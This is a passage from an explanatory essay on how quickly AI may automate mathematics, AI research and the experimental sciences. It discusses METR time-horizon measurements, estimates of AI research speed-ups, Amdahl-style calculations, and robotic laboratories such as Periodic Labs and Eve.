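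The tests cover only two dates, whereas a theorem that begins "for every date" covers all of them. Lean would reject any attempt to prove that this program is correct. Engineers can write such theorems about programs, but somebody has to state formally what the user wants, which raises the problem of faithful translation again.

A correct program may still be unacceptable. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that the human maintainers of software projects rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems. They objected to the code's quality and to breaches of their projects' conventions. Bessis similarly complained that other projects couldn't reuse some AI-written Lean code. That code still proved its theorem, whereas a company has to maintain its software for years.

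### How METR measures progress

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how this worked for its earlier set of tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve:

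probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b × log t − a))

Here t is the human time, and METR chooses a and b to fit the model's results. The horizon is the value of t at which b × log t equals a, because the probability is then one half. The horizon is an average over tasks that vary a great deal. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

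In May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The article gives the doubling time in METR's original results as four months, or an eightfold increase each year. The update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

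The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could really be anything from about 4 to 23 hours. Equal multiples of the horizon don't represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

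For the tasks that call for judgement, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which its researchers graded, and to score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the models scored the arguments less well than people did and that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The METR ratings quoted in the same article seem less harsh. METR rated the designs from a year ago "clearly below the bar" and those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". So the models are improving at this task too, though METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

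The same contrast can appear within one model. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise.

Ordinary work inside AI companies also seems harder for models than benchmarks suggest. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its models did worse on tasks set by its employees than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Part of this gap may come from how people time the tasks, though that could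 hardly explain a factor of 33 by itself. METR's contractors start without any knowledge of a project, so they take longer than an employee who knows it well, and the same work counts as a longer task.

### AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

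The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR took no payment and worked from staff interviews and from internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the period of comparison as March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone.

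Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers. METR could disclose the removals and publish its main conclusions about risk. It also acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

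A speed-up of 1.7 times is still far from automation. If labour were the only limit on progress, AI would produce that speed-up by taking over about 41% of the work, by the same arithmetic as for the engineer's week. AI research also needs computing power, so the true share could be higher. METR (2026) evaluated the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 and found a substantial improvement on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

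Lifland and colleagues expect that to change soon, forecasting that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company forced to choose would keep its AI researchers over the best human researchers in the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029. The new forecast relies heavily on METR's estimate, and the group published it quickly, warning that the modelling might contain errors. If they are right, AI would largely automate AI research within about a year, and probably the remaining parts of mathematics too.

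### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over to the rest?

That forecast depends on transfer, meaning that training on tasks that are easy to check also improves performance on tasks that are hard to check. Automating AI research requires transfer because researchers have to choose questions and interpret ambiguous results. Automating mathematics requires it for theory building, though not for proving theorems.

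Patel thought Amodei's emphasis on verification suggested he doubted that skills transfer from tasks a computer can check to tasks it can't. People become good at both, Patel said, so if models learned in the same general way, verification shouldn't matter so much. Amodei replied that Anthropic already saw "substantial generalization" from verifiable tasks to others, and that this was why he was almost sure of his forecast. He argued that reinforcement learning is broadening as the training of language models once did, from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. Early language models were trained on narrow collections of text, such as fan fiction, and did poorly on other kinds. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the internet and began to generalise.

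The analogy is reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer Patel. GPT-2 improved because its training text came to include many more kinds of writing. If reinforcement learning has to broaden in the same way, developers will need ways to score tasks that are hard to check, which is the problem transfer would let them avoid. Amodei also gave no measurements, and his company benefits if investors and customers believe him.

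Patel added that without transfer, AI might not automate even software engineering, since engineers also write long memos about what to build. Amodei said those memos were the company's job rather than the engineer's, but conceded that engineers do write design documents. Excluding the memos makes the forecast for coding easier to meet, because it leaves much of the judgement to somebody else.

The mathematical results of 2026 can't settle the matter. Gary Marcus's doubts about what OpenAI's October results showed apply here, because a model trained on proofs would be expected to succeed at proofs whether or not that skill transfers to other fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on benchmarks sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, but it similarly warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify than programming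 and mathematics.

METR's judgement tasks are more useful evidence because they lie outside the easily checked fields. The gap in performance between those tasks and coding suggests that transfer is far from complete. The improvement on the judgement tasks from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" suggests that some transfer occurs, unless developers also trained their models on similar tasks with people grading the answers. Amodei is therefore probably right that transfer exists, but this evidence doesn't show that it is "substantial".

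If transfer is strong, mathematics will not stay ahead for long. The same models that prove theorems would soon be able to plan experiments, choose research questions and propose definitions, and AI research might be fully automated first because companies have the most to gain from it. If transfer is weak, AI would prove most theorems and do most routine coding, but AI research would still rely on people for judgement, even with its engineering automated. Mathematics could then lead for years, but only in proving theorems, because theory building would also still depend on people.

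Faster AI research could shorten or lengthen that lead. If the pace doubled everywhere, Hilton's lag of two to five years between mathematics and most white-collar work would shrink to one to two and a half years. But METR's estimate of a doubling applies to well-specified tasks. If the gains didn't transfer to less well-specified tasks, they would mostly help the fields already ahead, and the gap would grow.

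## The case for the experimental sciences

Physicists, chemists and biologists can't settle most questions by thinking alone. Somebody has to heat a powder, grow cells or run a clinical trial, and that takes time however clever the researcher is. This suggests that AI will automate these sciences long after mathematics. But some of the people building AI scientists, systems meant to carry out research from hypothesis to interpretation, see experiments as an advantage because AI can learn things from them that nobody has written down.

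The best-known prediction of rapid progress in biology, Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, does not put biology ahead of mathematics. Amodei assumes that AI will succeed in mathematics and asks how quickly biology could follow. He considers the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives, which he defines as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can prove unsolved theorems.

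He answers that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few researchers tend to make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

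The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because biologists spent part of those 25 years on experiments to find out how CRISPR works. Amodei's examples are also all discoveries that succeeded. If equally clever ideas often failed in the laboratory, experiments hold biology back more than his examples suggest.

### Five limits on intelligence

Amodei names five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, and most of them constrain biology far more than mathematics.

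The first is how long experiments take. Cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and human trials years, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. In mathematics, the Lean community certified even the 17-million-line Riemann proof within about a day.

The experimental sciences also need data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except by speeding up construction of a bigger accelerator. Biology has plenty of data, but the data are poor. When Amodei measured proteins as a researcher, his results didn't show which types of cell the proteins had come from. Mathematics needs no measurements, though training AI on it requires a supply of good problems.

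Some systems are intrinsically complex. Human metabolism, for example, has so many interacting parts that biologists struggle to isolate the effect of any one. Mathematics has an intrinsic limit too. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent list of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that nobody can prove or disprove from those axioms. But few problems mathematicians care about have turned out to be of this kind.

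Human constraints include the law, ethics and people's habits. Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work, since only a huge study can detect a small benefit. By contrast, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. Nobody needs permission to prove a theorem, but in Thurston's view the work isn't finished until people have read and understood the proof, which is slow.

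Physical laws, such as the minimum energy that a computation requires, apply to both fields, but computers are still far from that minimum.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of these limits, for instance by developing cell experiments to replace slower ones on animals. The limits also mostly affect how fast a science can advance, not how much of the work AI can do. If AI and robots did everything in a laboratory, its science would be fully automated even if the cells grew no faster. Amodei also imagines a "virtual biologist" that tells people which experiments to run, as a professor directs graduate students. People would still do a large share of the work, but AI would direct biology more than it now directs mathematics.

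### When only the thinking gets faster

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 50 thinking and 50 waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, the thinking takes half a day and the project takes 50.5 days, so it goes about 2 times faster. A project with 99 days of thinking and one day of experiment would take 1.99 days, or about 50 times faster. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law:

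speed-up = 1 ÷ (experimental share + thinking share ÷ 100)

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives a more general formula:

speed-up = (1 − s + s × λ^(−b))^(−1/b)

Here s is the share of spending that goes on the tasks AI improves, λ is how many times more productive AI makes them, and b depends on how much slow tasks hold up the rest. If the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, b is 1 and the formula reduces to the simple one above. Jones cites estimates from hundreds of fields that imply b is about one half for the typical field, though the estimates come from differences between researchers rather than between machines.

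When b is one half, the speed-ups are larger because a laboratory can put what it saves on thinking into more experiments. The table compares the two calculations when AI makes thinking 100 times more productive.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Simple calculation | Jones's formula, with b = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times faster | 1.2 times faster |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 28 |
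| 99% | 50 | 84 |

A lab with more money can run a thousand cell cultures at once, but it can't make them grow faster. Jones's formula therefore suits a search through many independent compounds better than a long chain of experiments. Amodei makes a similar distinction. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, because many projects could run in parallel, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

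Amodei's tenfold acceleration would require thinking to make up about 91% of the work by the simple calculation, or 76% by Jones's formula. That is hard to believe of drug development, which includes years of trials. It is more plausible for the discoveries Amodei has in mind, if many of them depend on somebody noticing a connection. Better thinking could also reduce the number of experiments a project needs, which neither calculation allows for.

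Jones concludes that superintelligence could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design but might do so only modestly in drug development or particle physics. He also finds that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. In one of his examples, AI that is infinitely good at a quarter of human research tasks can at most quadruple the rate of progress, while AI that is infinitely good at 90% of them can multiply it by up to 225. For an experimental science, reaching 90% would probably require robots.

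### Learning from the laboratory

Periodic Labs is building robotic laboratories to train AI. Its founders are Liam Fedus, a co-creator of ChatGPT, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led materials research at Google DeepMind. "Nature is our RL environment," Fedus says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, meaning that experiments will supply the scores for reinforcement learning. In one of the labs, robots will mix powders and heat them to make new materials. Superconductors, for example, carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. If the goal is a better superconductor, the score can be that temperature. The record at ordinary pressure is about 135 kelvin, or −138 °C.

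This signal has two advantages over a formal proof. It is a number, so a slightly better material can earn a slightly better score, while Lean only accepts or rejects. It also avoids the risk of mistranslating a problem into formal language. Cubuk calls the signal "hard to hack". Ross King, who pioneered robot scientists, similarly says in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that "nature is honest". Experimental results may still be noisy.

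A company with its own laboratory can also produce data that nobody else has. Fedus recalls a colleague finding that published values of a single physical property differed by many orders of magnitude. Researchers also rarely publish failures, so training a model only on papers gives it a distorted picture of what works. Periodic's laboratory records the hypothesis, method and result of each experiment, even when the result is negative. According to 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), Periodic's scientists soon had more data than they could interpret. AI helps most at that point, when thinking slows the work more than experiments do. In September 2026 the company released Periodic Neon, a model trained on its laboratory data to interpret X-ray patterns that reveal how a material's atoms are arranged. It beat GPT-6 Astra on the company's own benchmark.

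The history of AI also offers some support. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, published in 2021, predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. A public database now holds its predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and AlphaFold's creators won a Nobel Prize in 2024. AI began to settle famous conjectures in mathematics only in 2026, so biology was ahead for several years if the fields are compared by the hardest result AI had achieved in each.

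But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that people had spent decades determining by experiment, and Fedus points out that materials science has no comparable dataset. AlphaFold also didn't automate much of biologists' work, since it doesn't choose questions or run experiments. Jones uses it as an example of a huge gain on a narrow task that does little by itself to speed up drug design.

The greatest difficulty with learning from experiments is the number of attempts required. If Periodic trained a model on 10,000 synthesis problems with 16 attempts at each, as in the mathematical training run that *Don't Waste Mistakes* describes, it would need 160,000 syntheses. A laboratory that completed 100 a day would take more than four years to go through the problems once. Periodic therefore also uses computer simulations, which are cheaper, and corrects them with experiments. That helps,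 but a model that learns mainly from simulations benefits less from the reliability of real experimental results.

Somebody also has to interpret what the instruments show. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, was reported to have made dozens of inorganic compounds, but Ding and colleagues note that later scrutiny raised doubts about how it had identified them. If a model in training had been scored with the same analysis, it could have been rewarded for materials it hadn't made. A similar problem arises in mathematics when a Lean statement doesn't mean what its author intended, but the laboratory error may be harder to catch because checking takes another experiment.

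Neither Periodic's founders nor King argues that AI will automate laboratory science before mathematics. Cubuk said that language models had "gotten really good at logic and math" and that physics came next. Fedus attributes the early breakthrough in coding to how easily a computer can check programs. They argue that AI needs laboratories to advance beyond mathematics and code.

### Who runs the experiments

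Robots made scientific discoveries long before language models did. King and his colleagues built Adam to study what yeast genes do. Adam stored its background knowledge and competing hypotheses in formal logic. It chose experiments that would help decide between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis based on the results. King and his colleagues published the work in 2009, and he describes Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through such a cycle. But people had chosen the subject and designed the logical language, so Adam could consider only a narrow range of ideas.

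Newer systems range much more widely but often leave the physical work to people. *Robin* (2025) describes a system from the research organisation FutureHouse that searches the literature, proposes treatments and analyses experimental data. Its developers asked it for drugs for dry macular degeneration, a disease that damages eyesight. Robin suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and after repeated rounds of laboratory tests it identified ripasudil as the most effective drug tested. King's survey notes that Robin cannot fully automate experiments. Researchers had already suggested the same class of drugs for other diseases of the retina, so Robin's idea connected existing findings in a new way, much like the results Bessis expects from AI in mathematics. The laboratory results also do not show that the drug would save a patient's sight.

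Google's Co-Scientist uses several AI agents to propose, debate and rank biomedical hypotheses. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and laboratory tests on cells confirmed its suggestions. Like Robin, it relied on people to link its hypotheses with experiments. Both systems are evidence that AI can do some of the thinking in biology, but they don't show that it can do most of the work.

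A new version of Eve, Adam's successor, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden is a strong candidate for the most autonomous laboratory of 2026. Eve originally screened compounds for drug discovery. Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that researchers have now added language models and automated reasoning. The laboratory can identify biological questions about brewer's yeast, recommend experiments and evaluate the outcomes, with little human intervention. It combines the breadth of a language model with Adam's ability to test its own hypotheses. Yet 17 years after Adam's results, it still studies yeast, a cheap and fast-growing organism that suits robots unusually well.

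Robots are also taking over routine laboratory work. *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks has replaced laboratory benches with AI-controlled robots, and that developers of such laboratories want to relieve researchers of their most laborious tasks. At Northeastern University, an AI agent can set up an X-ray experiment, run it and change its approach partway through, according to *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* (Poltorak, 2026). *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes robots working around the clock on projects from battery chemistry to cancer therapy, but as its title indicates, people still have to fix them when they break down.

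Few AI scientist systems have had their results confirmed by outside validation while they were still running. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems, mostly in AI research, and found nine that could repeat the research cycle by themselves. Seven of these only reran steps mechanically, and the evidence that an eighth succeeded came only from its developers. The ninth had outside validation, but it predates language models.

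In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI agents had found an unusual DNA pattern in the genomes of viruses. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the discovery is controversial. Even if "CRISPR-like" is a fair description, the finding is closer to what biologists knew about CRISPR in the 1980s than to the gene-editing tool they later made from it. AI can search genetic sequences for patterns, but finding out what a pattern does and whether anyone can use it takes experiments.

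The cost of experiments also gives people a reason to keep control of what AI investigates. OpenAI could try about 4,000 mathematical problems and discard the failures, but in medicine each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, as Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. Zitnik envisages AI continuously reviewing hypotheses as results come in, while scientists choose which experiments to pursue.
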